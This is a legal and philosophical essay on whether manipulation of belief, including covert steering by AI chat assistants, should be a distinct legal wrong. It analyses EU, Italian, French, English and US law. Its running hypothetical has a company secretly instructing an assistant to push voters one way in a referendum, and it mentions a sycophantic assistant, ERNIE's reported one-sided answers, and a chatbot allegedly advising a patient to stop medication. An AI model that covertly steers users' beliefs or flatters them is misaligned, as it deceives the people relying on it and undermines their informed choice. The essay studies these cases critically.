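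### The Digital Services Act and standalone chatbots

The EU's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, regulates online services that carry other people's content, such as social networks and search engines. Article 25 forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Unlike the AI Act, it does not require significant harm. A typical breach would be a cancel button that is almost impossible to find. Choosing which facts to include in an answer is not obviously interface design. The article also does not apply to practices that consumer or data protection law already covers.

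Platforms must also explain the main factors that determine what their feeds recommend, and the largest must offer a version of the feed that does not rely on profiling. These rules would help Ana learn why she sees so many attacks on the mayor, but they might not change her opinion of him. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, switching off X's algorithm had no measurable effect on users' views.

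The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the risks their services pose to society, including negative effects on elections and public debate, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. A regulator can therefore act because a feed endangers an election, even if no user has lost money or fallen ill. European law already recognises this collective harm, but only as a risk that very large services must assess and reduce.

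Standalone chatbots mostly fall outside the Digital Services Act's rules. The law defines an online platform as a service that stores what its users provide and distributes it to the public at their request, whereas a chatbot writes its own answers and shows each one to a single person. A chatbot that searches the web might count as a search engine, but the strictest duties would apply only if it had 45 million monthly users. The European Commission notes that the AI Act can cover chatbots whose providers are outside the Digital Services Act, but the AI Act's ban on manipulation requires significant harm.

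A large social network has to consider the risks of its own features, including any chatbot built into it. If such a network offered the assistant from the referendum case inside its app, it would have to assess and reduce the danger to the vote. The company in that case has neither duty, because it offers the assistant as a separate service.

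## The case for a separate wrong and the case against it

Under existing law, the company in the referendum case could probably escape liability by stating in its terms of service that the assistant may take sides. Some philosophers, lawyers and human rights officials think the law should protect people's reasoning directly, so that nobody would have to show that they had lost money or become ill. Critics doubt that a separate wrong is necessary or that anyone could apply it fairly, and one legal theorist doubts that the law can control AI at all.

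### Manipulation as a wrong to the person

The simplest argument for a separate wrong has three premises:

1. A manipulator replaces a person's choice with his own without letting her weigh it.
2. This wrongs her even if she ends up no worse off.
3. The law should provide a remedy for serious wrongs of this kind.

It follows that the law should forbid serious manipulation without requiring proof of loss.

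In *Manipulation As Theft* (2022), Sunstein gives two reasons for thinking that manipulation wrongs people. The first, drawn from Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy, is that manipulation, like lying, takes away people's control over their own lives and insults their dignity. The second concerns people's welfare. People usually know their own circumstances better than outsiders do, so they tend to make better choices for themselves than outsiders would.

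The welfarist reason gives less support to a law against harmless manipulation, because on that view manipulation is wrong for the bad choices it tends to produce. It also fits the referendum case poorly, because a voter knows better than the company whether she can afford her rent, but not necessarily whether new buildings would lower it.

But many wrongs are legal. A man who lies to his wife about where he spent the evening wrongs her, but she cannot sue him for it. Sunstein therefore proposes a broad moral right not to be manipulated and a much narrower legal one, which he justifies by comparing the worst manipulation to theft. Suppose a gym offers a free month, and a clause deep in the contract turns it into a yearly membership at £30 a month. The gym has told no lie, so this may not be fraud, but the customer loses money she never knowingly agreed to pay. In *Why we need a right not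 to be manipulated* (The Guardian, 2025), Sunstein argues that the law should concentrate on cases like this, where people do not realise what they are committing themselves to and would have refused if they had.

The comparison with theft works in the gym case because the gym ends up with money the customer has lost. In the referendum case, the voter keeps her vote and casts it herself. Sunstein also counts attention among the things manipulators take, but the voter wanted to talk to the assistant and got useful answers. The comparison therefore supports stricter consumer law much better than it supports a separate wrong of manipulating beliefs.

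In the podcast episode *Cass Sunstein on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), Sunstein said that the most dangerous manipulation in America was probably political information that keeps people from seeing the world clearly. Yet he would allow few new lawsuits over what people post online. He also said that no legal system recognized a right not to be manipulated, and compared such a right to the right to privacy around the turn of the 20th century. The lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis had proposed a right to privacy in 1890 without making clear what it covered, and courts and legislatures worked out the details later. Privacy shows that a right can start out vague and become useful, though many vague proposals never do.

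### Rights to know and to think freely

Another argument starts from rights that people may already have. If everyone has a right to form beliefs without manipulation, and governments must protect people's rights against companies as well as officials, then governments must make such manipulation unlawful.

In *The Right to Know* (2021), the philosopher Lani Watson describes epistemic rights as rights to goods such as information, knowledge and truth. One example is a patient's right to her own medical test results. Watson argued in 2018 that the British media systematically violated such rights in their coverage of the Brexit referendum.

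A right to information is little use unless someone has a duty to provide it. A doctor has that duty because of the doctor-patient relationship, but a newspaper that supports the housing proposal has no general legal duty to print the case against it. The voter would have to show that the assistant was more like the doctor than the newspaper.

Hantula, Vahti and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic rights in the age of artificial intelligence*, a memorandum for the Finnish public innovation fund Sitra, adapt a framework by the communication scholar Hannu Nieminen. They list four rights: access to information, the skills to understand it, participation in public decisions, and freedom from coercion and undue influence. As they define it, the fourth right protects people forming opinions about AI from manipulation by those with the most power over knowledge. It would not help a voter who was manipulated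 about housing, although the principle could easily extend to other subjects. They offer the framework as a guide for public bodies, schools and companies, not as a basis for lawsuits.

Freedom of thought has a firmer legal basis. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, protects it absolutely, even in a public emergency, and more than 100 national constitutions recognise it. In *Freedom of thought*, Shaheed (2021), writing as Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, made the first attempt within the UN system to set out what the right covers. He reviews three ways of altering thought that scholars consider impermissible: coercion, direct changes to the brain, and manipulation, which works through a person's own psychological processes. He suggests four factors for deciding whether influence is manipulative.

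| Factor | Question | The referendum case |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Did the person freely agree to the practice, knowing what it was? | Users agreed to use the assistant but not to let it steer them |
| Concealment | Would a reasonable person be aware of the intended influence? | No, because the company hid its instruction |
| Unequal power | Does the stronger side promote one account and exclude others, with no way to object? | Yes, and users cannot switch the instruction off |
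| Harm | Did the influence cause harm, or did someone intend it to? | Probably none that existing law recognises |

Some of the experts Shaheed cites consider harm essential to manipulation. Others think it only makes manipulation worse, and under that view the company has probably violated its users' freedom of thought. The European Court of Human Rights has said that "thoughts" can include an intention to vote for a particular party.

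Treating freedom of thought as absolute also makes courts less likely to extend it to manipulation. If the right covered every mild manipulation, officials could not justify any of it, however good the reason, whereas they can justify restricting speech to protect public safety. Judges therefore have a strong incentive to read the right narrowly. The Covenant's drafters also said that coercion did not include "moral or intellectual persuasion", and the UN committee that oversees the Covenant has almost always decided cases on other grounds.

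Human rights treaties bind governments, so the voter's complaint would be that her government had failed to protect her from the company. Spain's Constitutional Court has come close to accepting this kind of argument. According to Shaheed, it found that political microtargeting, which uses personal data to tailor messages to small groups, threatened the constitution's guarantee of ideological freedom.

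Article 3 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects mental integrity, but Millennium Post's *Defending Minds From Algorithms* notes that many of the leading European cases on the subject arose from coercion or medical treatment. In its 2019 *Declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes*, the Council of Europe asked member states to hold public debates on where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and to provide effective legal guarantees against manipulation. The declaration is a political commitment that voters cannot enforce in court. These texts are good evidence that governments consider independent thought worth protecting, but they do not specify what a company must do or avoid.

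### A loss that no one can show alone

Suppose the city also has 500,000 voters who do not use the assistant, and they support the housing proposal by 320,000 to 180,000. If everybody votes, the proposal fails by 780,000 to 720,000 without the company's instruction and passes by 770,000 to 730,000 with it. The opponents lose because of the instruction, but none of them can show a loss different from everyone else's. Supporters argue that, because damage-based law mostly depends on individual claimants, a large public loss will have no remedy unless the law creates a separate wrong.

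Older law offers a model. Someone who blocks a public road commits a public nuisance, even if each traveller loses only a few minutes. A traveller usually cannot sue unless she suffers special damage, such as an injury, but a public authority can act for everybody. American courts have also protected voters directly. In *Baker v. Carr* (1962), the Supreme Court let Tennessee voters challenge electoral districts so unequal that some votes counted for much less than others. The voters did not have to prove that fairer districts would have changed any result.

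The comparison with unequal districts is limited because the referendum gives every ballot the same weight. Adding up small effects also cannot by itself show that the conduct was wrong. If a newspaper owner had won over 50,000 voters with signed editorials, the opponents would have lost just as much, and most people would consider that ordinary politics. The public loss matters only if something was already wrong with how the company gained its supporters. If so, the scale of the loss is a good reason for a public authority to act even when each voter's complaint is small.

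### Wrongs that need no material loss

The legal scholar Eric Posner argues in *The Law, Economics, and Psychology of Manipulation* (2016) that the law should provide no remedy for manipulation that causes no harm, because it provides none for harmless fraud. He is right about fraud, but several other wrongs do not require material loss.

Trespass is the clearest example. In *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes* (1997), a company delivered a mobile home across a Wisconsin couple's snow-covered field after they had refused permission. The field was unharmed, but the jury awarded the couple $1 for the trespass and $100,000 in punitive damages, and the state's supreme court upheld both awards. A field has a clear boundary, and its owner can tell everyone to keep off it, but nobody could live with a rule that required people to ask permission before affecting what someone else thinks.

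The law of battery, which protects the body, is a better comparison because people cannot avoid all contact with one another. English law treats unwanted touching as a wrong even if it causes no injury, but makes an exception for contact that is generally acceptable in daily life, such as jostling in a crowd. Judges could try to make a similar exception for ordinary influence, but this would be harder because people broadly agree that jostling is acceptable and disagree about whether frightening advertisements are.

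A person can suffer a legal wrong without noticing it. In *Murray v Ministry of Defence* (1988), the House of Lords said that someone can claim for false imprisonment even if she did not know she was confined. But the damages may be tiny. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court awarded £1 to a man whom the government had detained under a secret policy, because it would have detained him anyway under its published one. A manipulated voter who would have supported the housing proposal anyway might receive a similar sum.

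Defamation law goes further, because it treats a change in people's beliefs as the damage. If a newspaper falsely calls a shopkeeper a thief, he loses his neighbours' good opinion. English courts used to presume that a libel had caused damage. Since 2013 claimants have had to show serious harm to their reputation, but judges can infer it from the seriousness of the accusation and the number of people who read it, without evidence from any reader who changed his mind. The voter cannot rely on this directly, because defamation requires a false statement and the assistant told the truth. The law also protects the shopkeeper, not the neighbours who now believe something false about him, and the voter is in the neighbours' position.

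American privacy law provides a remedy for secret intrusion. In *Hamberger v. Eastman* (1964), New Hampshire's highest court let a couple sue a landlord who had hidden a listening device in their bedroom, even though they did not allege that anyone had listened. As in the referendum case, the victims did not know what was happening. But the landlord's device could take private information from the couple, while the company's instruction changed what voters learned about a public question. Extending privacy law to cover what a person learns about the world, as well as what others learn about her, would be a considerable step.

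European data protection law explicitly allows compensation for "non-material damage". Austria's postal company had used an algorithm to guess people's political leanings, and a man it had linked to a party he did not support claimed €1,000 because the guess had upset and offended him. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that he had to prove damage as well as a breach of the rules, but that the damage did not have to reach any particular level of seriousness.

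The voter might therefore have a claim if the assistant used what she had said about herself to choose its arguments, since the company never told her that it would use her data for that purpose. She would still have to show that this had distressed her. The company could also avoid the claim by giving every user the same one-sided arguments, which would be almost as persuasive if the *Levers* findings on personalisation are correct. Large groups face a further obstacle in Britain, where the UK Supreme Court in *Lloyd v Google* (2021) rejected a claim on behalf of about four million iPhone users whom Google had secretly tracked, because the claimant had not tried to prove what any of them had suffered.

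These examples show that the law can recognise a harm without material loss, but they do not establish that manipulation of belief is such a harm, because each concerns something with a fairly clear boundary, such as a person's land, body, reputation or data.

### Objections and replies

Most influence mixes reasons with pressure. A doctor who tells a smoker about lung cancer gives him a good reason to stop and also frightens him. A law against manipulating beliefs could therefore cover almost any conversation, unless judges decided how much pressure was too much. Courts already handle some mixed cases. Under American employment law, a dismissed worker can win at least a partial remedy if race was one of several reasons for the dismissal. In the referendum case, a regulator could examine the instruction, which has a single purpose, and avoid sorting good reasons from bad in a million conversations.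 No such instruction exists when an assistant merely agrees with everyone, so the objection still mostly applies in that case.

Another objection is that existing law already covers the serious cases. Families can sue when a chatbot contributes to a death, and consumer agencies can act when a company lies about its product. On this view, the remaining cases are too minor or too rare to justify a new law. Defenders of a separate wrong reply that these laws protect people's reasoning only incidentally. Colarocco argues in *Europe's AI Rulebook Leaves the Mind Exposed* that European laws on data, products and unfair trading leave gaps because none of them is designed to protect a person's inner life.

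The reply shows that there is a gap but not that it matters much in practice. Nobody has yet documented a company doing what the company in the referendum case does, though there are milder examples. *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy* (Cheong, 2024) draws on media reports that ERNIE, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, avoided criticising Chinese policies while readily criticising those of other countries. Hidden steering is hard to detect from outside, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that it does not happen.

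Manipulated people are often content with their new beliefs, and a court that overruled them would seem to respect them less than the manipulator did. Users may also help to mislead themselves. Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, discuss the media scholar Simone Natale's idea of "banal deception", which blends into everyday use and partly depends on the user's involvement. They conclude that users need more awareness and better tools as well as stronger enforcement.

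One answer is to separate a belief from the way a person came to hold it. Someone who learns about the secret instruction may still support the housing proposal and be angry with the company. If she minds neither the belief nor the method, it is hard to see why she should receive compensation. Her indifference does not excuse the company's treatment of everyone else, just as one patient's gratitude would not excuse a surgeon who operated on all his patients without their consent.

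A more serious danger is that the state would decide which beliefs people had formed properly. Shaheed reports a warning that governments might use a duty to promote free thought to justify propaganda and re-education. He also describes reports that China has promoted its detention camps in Xinjiang as a way to "wash brains" of extreme religious ideas. A government could present such a programme as a cure for manipulation.

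To reduce this risk, a law could regulate only the method of influence. Judges can decide whether a company hid its instruction without deciding whether new housing lowers rents, and the same rule would apply if the company had favoured "no". But a government could still enforce a neutral rule selectively, by investigating only the assistants that criticised it. A regulator independent of ministers, whose decisions a court could review, would limit this danger but not remove it.

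Advertisers, preachers and politicians would have particular reason to worry about a separate wrong of manipulation. A sermon about hell may frighten a listener into belief, and a perfume advertisement gives hardly any reasons to buy the perfume. Laws on religious conversion suggest the worry is realistic. The Indian state of Uttar Pradesh forbids conversion by "undue influence" and "allurement" as well as by force and fraud, and human rights organisations have accused the police of using the law against Christians and Muslims.

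A law limited to hidden influence would exempt most sermons and advertisements, because the audience knows who is speaking and why. It would still cover a missionary who befriended people without mentioning his purpose, which many people would find excessive. Sunstein proposes starting with consumers and investors and being very careful with politics. That would protect political debate but leave out the referendum case.

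### Whether the law can reach AI at all

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that no wrong built from existing legal concepts could hold the power of AI to account. His example starts with a company copying books from the internet to train a model. Authors call the copying illegal and the company calls it legal, but both accept that copyright law applies. Veitch thinks the distinction between legal and illegal no longer applies once the trained model makes decisions that nobody programmed, because the model is not a legal person, forms no intentions and does not fear punishment. He calls this "a-legality" and says that applying the law to such a system is like reading a criminal statute to a horse.

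In England, a horse's keeper may have to pay if the horse injures someone, even though nobody expects a horse to obey the law. The makers of defective machines are liable in a similar way. The law can therefore hold a company responsible for an assistant without treating the assistant as a person, and in the referendum case the company wrote the instruction itself. Veitch's argument is stronger for systems that nobody clearly controls, such as the AI agents he cites that operate on blockchains, which are shared digital records without a central owner. A court might find no keeper to sue in such a case.

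He also argues that law often authorises arbitrary power. English law, for instance, let husbands rape their wives with impunity until the 1990s. He anticipates the reply that England changed the law, and answers that controlling AI would require giving up basic features of modern law such as property and legal personality. That seems too strong. Legislators made manufacturers liable for defective products without abolishing property or legal personality, and a duty to disclose political instructions would be a smaller change.

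Tarsney is more optimistic and proposes stricter standards against deception and manipulation for AI-generated content than people apply to one another. There are good reasons for the difference. A canvasser who presents only his own side's arguments does nothing unusual, because the person at the door knows why he has come, and he may speak to 50 people in a day. An AI company can present equally one-sided arguments to a million people who think they are consulting a neutral source. Stricter rules for machines also seem to restrict human freedom less than stricter rules for people would. In *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, Stanger and Schneier (2026) argue that rights belong to human beings, who must answer for the machines they build. Sunstein accepts in *Conversations with Tyler* that AI systems have no free speech rights, but stresses that the people who make and use them do.

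A rule that covered only AI would treat similar conduct differently depending on the technology used. Colarocco points out that a company can avoid the EU's ban on manipulative AI by tuning an endless feed without machine learning, comparing versions on groups of users to find which keeps people scrolling.

Tarsney's test is also hard to apply to the referendum case, because it depends on what people would believe under "semi-ideal" conditions. Suppose that 60% of voters would support the housing proposal if they had plenty of time and good information. If the company raised support from 40% to 45%, it would have moved voters as a group closer to that view, and its assistant might pass the test. If only 20% would support the proposal under those conditions, the assistant would probably fail, although the company had done the same thing. A court would have to work out what well-informed voters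 would think of the proposal, which is close to deciding the referendum itself.

### What the law would have to protect

For the referendum case to count as a separate wrong, the law would have to protect something like people's interest in knowing when a source they rely on for information is under orders to change their minds. An interest in money, health or accurate beliefs would not cover the case, because nobody lost money or fell ill and the assistant said nothing false. An interest in keeping one's opinions unchanged would be too broad, since every good teacher would violate it.

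The law already protects a similar interest in business. If a buyer's agent secretly takes a payment from the seller, he generally has to hand it over to the buyer, even if she paid a fair price. She was entitled to an agent who worked only for her, or at least to know that he did not. A chat assistant is not an agent in this legal sense, and its users might reasonably expect less loyalty from it. But many rely on it to tell them what matters, and the company took advantage of that.

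If the law protected this interest, the company would have wronged every voter who asked its assistant about the proposal, including those who already supported it and those who were not persuaded. Nobody would have to identify the people who changed their minds. A disclosure would have to be clear enough for users to notice, so a sentence deep in the terms of service would not be a defence. Ana's feed and the sycophantic assistant would fall outside the wrong, because nobody ordered them to favour a side. Cheong's definition of AI manipulation does not require intent, so a law based on it could cover both. Such a law could also cover much of what ordinary assistants do, since they often influence people who are not fully aware of it.

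A court may still award very little for the violation of an individual interest of this kind. If each of the million voters received £1, as did the man whom the British government detained under a secret policy, the company would pay £20 for each of the 50,000 supporters it gained. A wealthy campaign might be willing to pay that. To deter such a campaign, the law would also have to protect the public's interest in holding a vote without anyone secretly controlling what a large part of the electorate hears, and let a public authority seek a penalty that reflects the effect on all one million voters.

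## Defining the wrong precisely enough to punish it

A public authority can penalise a company for secretly steering a million voters only if the law describes the wrong clearly enough that the company could have known it was committing one. Italy had a crime of mental domination for half a century, but its Constitutional Court abolished it in 1981 because judges could not reliably tell when it had happened. France and England have since written narrower offences that work better, mainly because they require harm that a court can observe, but none of these offences would cover the referendum case.

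### Vagueness and overbreadth

Criminal law must define offences precisely, partly to give people fair warning and partly so that police, prosecutors and judges cannot decide case by case what counts as a crime. Cincinnati once made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a pavement and behave in a way "annoying" to passers-by. The US Supreme Court struck this down in *Coates v. Cincinnati* (1971). Nobody could know in advance what would annoy a stranger, and the police could use the rule against anyone whose appearance or opinions they disliked.

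Even a perfectly clear law can be overbroad. In the 1980s the authority that ran Los Angeles airport banned all "First Amendment activities" from the terminal. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1987 because it would have covered even talking and reading. Adding detail to a law can often cure vagueness but not overbreadth. A law against any statement by a chatbot about a ballot question would be clear, but it would forbid the chatbot to tell a voter when the polls open.

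Courts demand the most precision when a law carries a prison sentence or restricts speech. They accept looser terms in civil rules for businesses, which is partly why consumer law can forbid "unfair" practices. Judges can also clarify a loose term through their decisions, as Italian judges had 50 years to do for the crime of plagio. The European Court of Human Rights considers such decisions when it assesses whether an offence is clear enough.

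### The Italian crime of plagio

Article 603 of Italy's 1930 penal code, which Mussolini's government drew up, made *plagio* a crime. It punished anyone who subjected another person to his power so as to reduce that person to "a total state of subjection". The penalty was 5 to 15 years in prison. For the Romans, *plagium* was the crime of enslaving a free man or stealing another man's slave, but the 1930 code had a separate article on slavery, so *plagio* had to mean something else.

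The drafters never settled what the crime covered. According to the Italian Constitutional Court's *Brainwashing Controversies* (1981), an English translation of the judgment that abolished the crime, most of the parliamentary committee wanted to merge the two articles, but the minister of justice kept them apart. He said that the criminal took complete possession of the victim's personality, but that the victim might still be free to travel and write letters. He also held that the victim's consent was no defence.

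CESNUR, a centre for the study of new religions, published the translation. Its director, Massimo Introvigne, has long criticised laws against cults, and much of the English commentary on plagio comes from him or from outlets that share his views. The judgment itself is a better guide than this commentary to what the court decided.

Until 1968 prosecutors brought very few cases, and every one ended in acquittal. In 1961 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court, considered the case of a schoolteacher who had seduced a girl and kept her locked in a tiny house. It ruled that the crime depended on the victim's state of mind, and that her living conditions were only circumstantial evidence of it. It also described the crime as a "complete or almost complete" suppression of free will, although Article 603 required subjection to be total.

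The only conviction came in 1968, when a Rome court sentenced Aldo Braibanti to nine years. Braibanti was a philosopher, a former anti-Fascist partisan and a gay man with radical left-wing views. He had taken two young men into his home as secretaries, and the prosecution claimed he had broken their will by depriving them of food, sleep and outside contact. An appeal court shortened the sentence, and Bitter Winter, an outlet that campaigns against anti-cult laws, reports that he served two years because the court gave him credit for his part in the resistance.

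One of the young men, Giovanni Sanfratello, denied in court that Braibanti had controlled him. Sanfratello's family had earlier sent him by force to a psychiatric hospital, where doctors gave him electric shocks. His denial did not help Braibanti, because consent was no defence and a victim with no will of his own would be expected to defend his master. The appeal judges described such a victim as an automaton who accepts another man's ideas as the only way to develop his personality.

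The novelists Alberto Moravia and Umberto Eco were among those who campaigned against the crime. Critics argued that religious groups commonly used similar methods of indoctrination, and that the court had really convicted Braibanti for the ideas he taught (Introvigne, CESNUR, 2002). Introvigne has a stake in this argument, but the facts of the trial support it fairly well.

### Why the court abolished it

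The Constitutional Court considered the crime because of a different case, in which Emilio Grasso, a Catholic priest, was accused of turning young followers against their families. In November 1978 an investigating judge in Rome asked the court whether Article 603 was compatible with Article 25 of the Italian constitution, which requires the law to define crimes in advance, and Article 21, which protects free expression. The judge feared that the crime could extend to ordinary religious, political or trade union recruitment.

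Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza 96/1981* (1981), the Italian text, sets out the arguments made in defence of the crime by the government and by two women who had joined the case against Grasso. The government's lawyers argued that people have to form thoughts before expressing them, so free expression does not justify cutting someone off from every other source of ideas. The women's lawyers proposed defining total subjection as preventing the victim from having independent relationships, through which she could compare what the accused told her with what other people said. Under this definition, a judge could ignore the content of the ideas and look for isolation, which leaves visible traces.

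The court rejected this reading because nothing in the article justified it. It then held that people must be able to understand the words of a criminal law, and that those words must describe something that can really happen and that judges can verify with current knowledge. A law against casting the evil eye would meet only the first requirement, so every conviction under it would be arbitrary.

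Article 603 failed because judges could not reliably separate persuasion, which leaves the listener able to weigh an argument and refuse it, from suggestion, which supposedly does not. The court accepted that one person's mind can depend heavily on another's, but observed that this also happens between lovers, priests and believers, teachers and pupils, and doctors and patients. To find a crime in such a relationship, a judge would have to assess three things:

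- the strength of the influence, although everyone is suggestible to some degree and no scale exists for the point at which a person stops being free
- the listener's earlier inclinations, because he may have been ready to accept the ideas anyway
- the result, which in practice means asking whether the person now behaves in a socially approved way.

The Corte costituzionale also rejected the suggestion that a victim's pain after separation could prove earlier subjection, since people suffer when any close relationship ends. It noted that no judge had ever established total subjection, and that punishing "almost total" subjection meant punishing something the legislature had not described. The court compared the article to a *mina vagante*, a drifting mine, because it could apply to any case of psychological dependence on another person. Because it found a breach of Article 25, the court did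 not rule on free expression.

Part of this reasoning is weaker when applied to a chat assistant. The company has the instruction it gave the assistant, and often the conversations too, whereas a priest leaves no complete record of what he has said to each follower. Randomised experiments also account for what people were already inclined to believe, but their averages do not show a court what happened to one person, whatever an expert on mental control might say about her. The danger of judging by results remains, because a court that finds an opinion absurd will more readily believe that somebody implanted it.

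Several attempts to revive the crime have failed. In 1992 the law professor Michele Del Re persuaded the drafters of a new penal code to include a ban on "psychagogic practices" that condition the personality. Critics thought the ban even vaguer than the old article. When the Senate considered a crime of mental manipulation in 2005, a commission of Protestant churches warned that it could criminalise any conversion brought about by preaching and example.

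### The French offence of psychological subjection

French legislators had the same difficulty in 2001. They considered a crime of "mental manipulation" but could not define it without restricting personal freedom too much, according to the Conseil d'Etat's *Avis sur un projet de loi* (2023), an opinion by the body that advises the government on bills. They instead made it a crime to abuse the weakness of someone already in a state of subjection. France's highest criminal court ruled in 2016 that this wording was clear enough.

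Prosecutors could use the 2001 offence against extreme control of belief when it led to a visible loss. Thierry Tilly convinced 11 members of an aristocratic family that a Masonic conspiracy threatened them. They cut themselves off from the world for years and lost millions of euros. In 2013 an appeal court sentenced him to ten years in prison for that offence and related ones. He would have been much harder to prosecute if the family had believed in the conspiracy but kept their money and gone on with their lives.

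The French Parliament's *Loi no 2024-420 du 10 mai 2024* (2024) went further by punishing the creation of the state itself, without requiring proof that anyone abused it. A prosecutor has to establish that:

1. The accused placed or kept a person in a state of psychological or physical subjection.
2. The subjection resulted from serious or repeated pressure, or from techniques capable of altering her judgement.
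3. It seriously damaged her physical or mental health, or led her to do, or not do, something with gravely harmful results for herself.

The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a fine of €375,000. It rises to five years and €750,000 if the offender used an online service or a digital medium, so a case involving a chatbot would normally start at the higher level.

Supporters in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, argued that the offence filled a gap and would help victims obtain compensation. The Sénat, the upper house, deleted it from the bill in December 2023. A committee report by the Sénat (2024) then recommended rejecting the whole bill because the two houses could not agree. The committee thought the offence wrongly treated every form of control alike, and feared it would weaken existing laws on domestic violence. The French constitution allows the Assemblée to pass a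 bill without the Sénat's agreement, and it did so in April 2024.

In decision 2024-865 DC of 7 May 2024, the Constitutional Council, which reviews laws before they take effect, struck down only Article 2, on the work of local security councils, so the new offence came into force. The Council does not necessarily examine every article of a law, so the offence's survival is weaker evidence of its precision than a ruling on its wording would be.

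It is unclear whether the offence covers speech to a general audience. The Conseil d'Etat objected that the first draft was very broad, and the government added the word "direct" to limit the offence to acts aimed at an identified person and exclude general talk on a social network. The enacted text does not contain that word. A prosecutor could therefore try to use the offence against an influencer with thousands of followers, but would still have to identify somebody in a state of subjection. A chatbot speaks to one person at a time, so it fits even the narrower version.

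Courts have had little time to settle such questions. The offence covers only conduct that took place or continued after it came into force, and cases about psychological control often take years. The law contains no exception for AI, but French criminal law generally requires intention for offences of this kind. A company whose assistant gradually isolated a user would have a strong defence if nobody there intended this or knew it was happening. The referendum case involved intention, but no subjection and no gravely harmful act.

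The same law created a more precise offence of pressing a sick person to abandon treatment. It applies if the accused presents stopping treatment as good for the patient's health when, on current medical knowledge, doing so is clearly likely to have particularly serious consequences. The alleged advice to Bowen Wan to stop taking her epilepsy medication would come close to meeting this definition. The Conseil d'Etat had advised against the original version because existing offences covered most of the conduct and the new one could restrict scientific debate. Parliament added protection for whistleblowers and for patients who choose freely after receiving clear and complete information. Judges can use medical knowledge as a standard outside the victim's mind, but they have no comparable standard for opinions about housing.

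### The English offence of controlling or coercive behaviour

In England and Wales, section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 makes it an offence to control or coerce a partner or relative repeatedly or continuously. The behaviour must have a serious effect on the victim, meaning that they have feared violence on at least two occasions or have suffered serious alarm or distress that substantially affects their daily life. The prosecution must also show that the accused knew or ought to have known that the behaviour would have this effect.

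Government guidance, rather than the Act itself, lists examples of controlling behaviour, such as cutting someone off from her friends, tracking her phone and taking her wages. Scotland put a similar list in its Domestic Abuse Act of 2018 and went further by allowing a conviction without proof that the victim suffered harm, as long as a reasonable person would think harm likely. A legislature can therefore do without proof of the victim's reaction if it describes the conduct and its likely effects in enough detail.

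Official statistics suggest that few reports lead to conviction. Police in England and Wales recorded almost 25,000 of these offences in the year to March 2020, and more than 40,000 three years later. Around 2020 the courts convicted only a few hundred people a year, or roughly one or two for every hundred reports. The true proportion may be somewhat higher, because conviction figures usually count only the most serious offence in a case, which leaves out some abusers whose main conviction was for assault. Even a clearly defined offence can be hard to prove when it consists of many small acts in private.

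| | Italy, 1930 | France, 2024 | England and Wales, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Subjecting someone to one's power, by any means | Serious or repeated pressure, or techniques capable of altering judgement | Repeated or continuous control or coercion of a partner or relative |
| Required result | Total subjection | Subjection, with serious damage to health or a gravely harmful act or omission | Fear of violence at least twice, or serious distress that substantially affects daily life |
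| Maximum prison term | 15 years | 3 years, or up to 7 in aggravated cases | 5 years |
| Record | One conviction, then abolished | In force, with little case law | In force, with hundreds of convictions a year |

The offences that survive require more than a state of mind. A court can hear evidence that a woman stopped seeing her friends or that a man gave away his house without measuring how persuaded they were. The offences also limit the conduct they cover, in England to certain relationships and in France to certain kinds of pressure. Section 76 would probably have done much better than Article 603 under the Italian test, because a court can verify fear and changed routines. Its survival does not prove that it would have passed, however, because English judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament.

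Because they are defined so precisely, both offences leave out people whose beliefs changed without visible harm. The English offence would not cover a chat assistant even if the harm were visible, because an assistant is neither a partner nor a relative.

### What free expression protects

A ban could be precise and still be unconstitutional if it restricted too much speech. American law strongly protects persuasion, including persuasion by companies in referendums. Massachusetts once forbade companies to spend money to influence most referendums that did not affect their business. The Supreme Court struck this down in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), reasoning that advocacy's power to persuade voters was hardly a reason to suppress it. So the company in the referendum case could spend its whole budget openly campaigning for "yes".

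False statements have some protection too. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. Congress replaced it with a law that, like fraud law, applies only when the liar wants money, property or some other tangible benefit. A lower federal court later struck down Ohio's ban on false statements about election candidates. If a state may not generally punish election lies, it will struggle to punish a misleading selection of true facts.

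In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court's majority wrote that a platform expresses itself when it compiles a feed according to its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. The Court sent the cases back without finally deciding whether the state laws were valid, and left open whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are also expression. Ana's feed, which nobody designed to criticise the mayor, may therefore have less First Amendment protection than a feed whose owner has chosen a side. The judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* did not settle whether the same reasoning applies to chatbots. If it does, the deliberate instruction in the referendum case makes the conduct harder to ban, even though it makes the wrong easy to define.

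Secrecy is a more promising target than persuasion, though it also has some protection. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Court sided with a woman whom Ohio had fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. But it has upheld laws that make campaigners reveal who pays for election advertising. A disclosure rule that applied only to companies running assistants on a large scale would be more like those laws than the leaflet law, but courts would still examine it closely if it applied only to political subjects.

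European courts allow more restrictions on speech if the law states them clearly and they are necessary in a democratic society. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the United Kingdom's ban on paid political advertising on television and radio, by nine votes to eight. A French law of 2018 lets a judge order platforms to stop the mass spread of misleading claims before a national vote if the spread is deliberate and either artificial or automated. The Constitutional Council allowed such orders only for claims that are obviously false or misleading and obviously likely to affect the vote. It excluded opinions, parodies and simple exaggerations. The Digital Services Act, the main European law on ranking, imposes duties on platforms but still lets them choose what to show.

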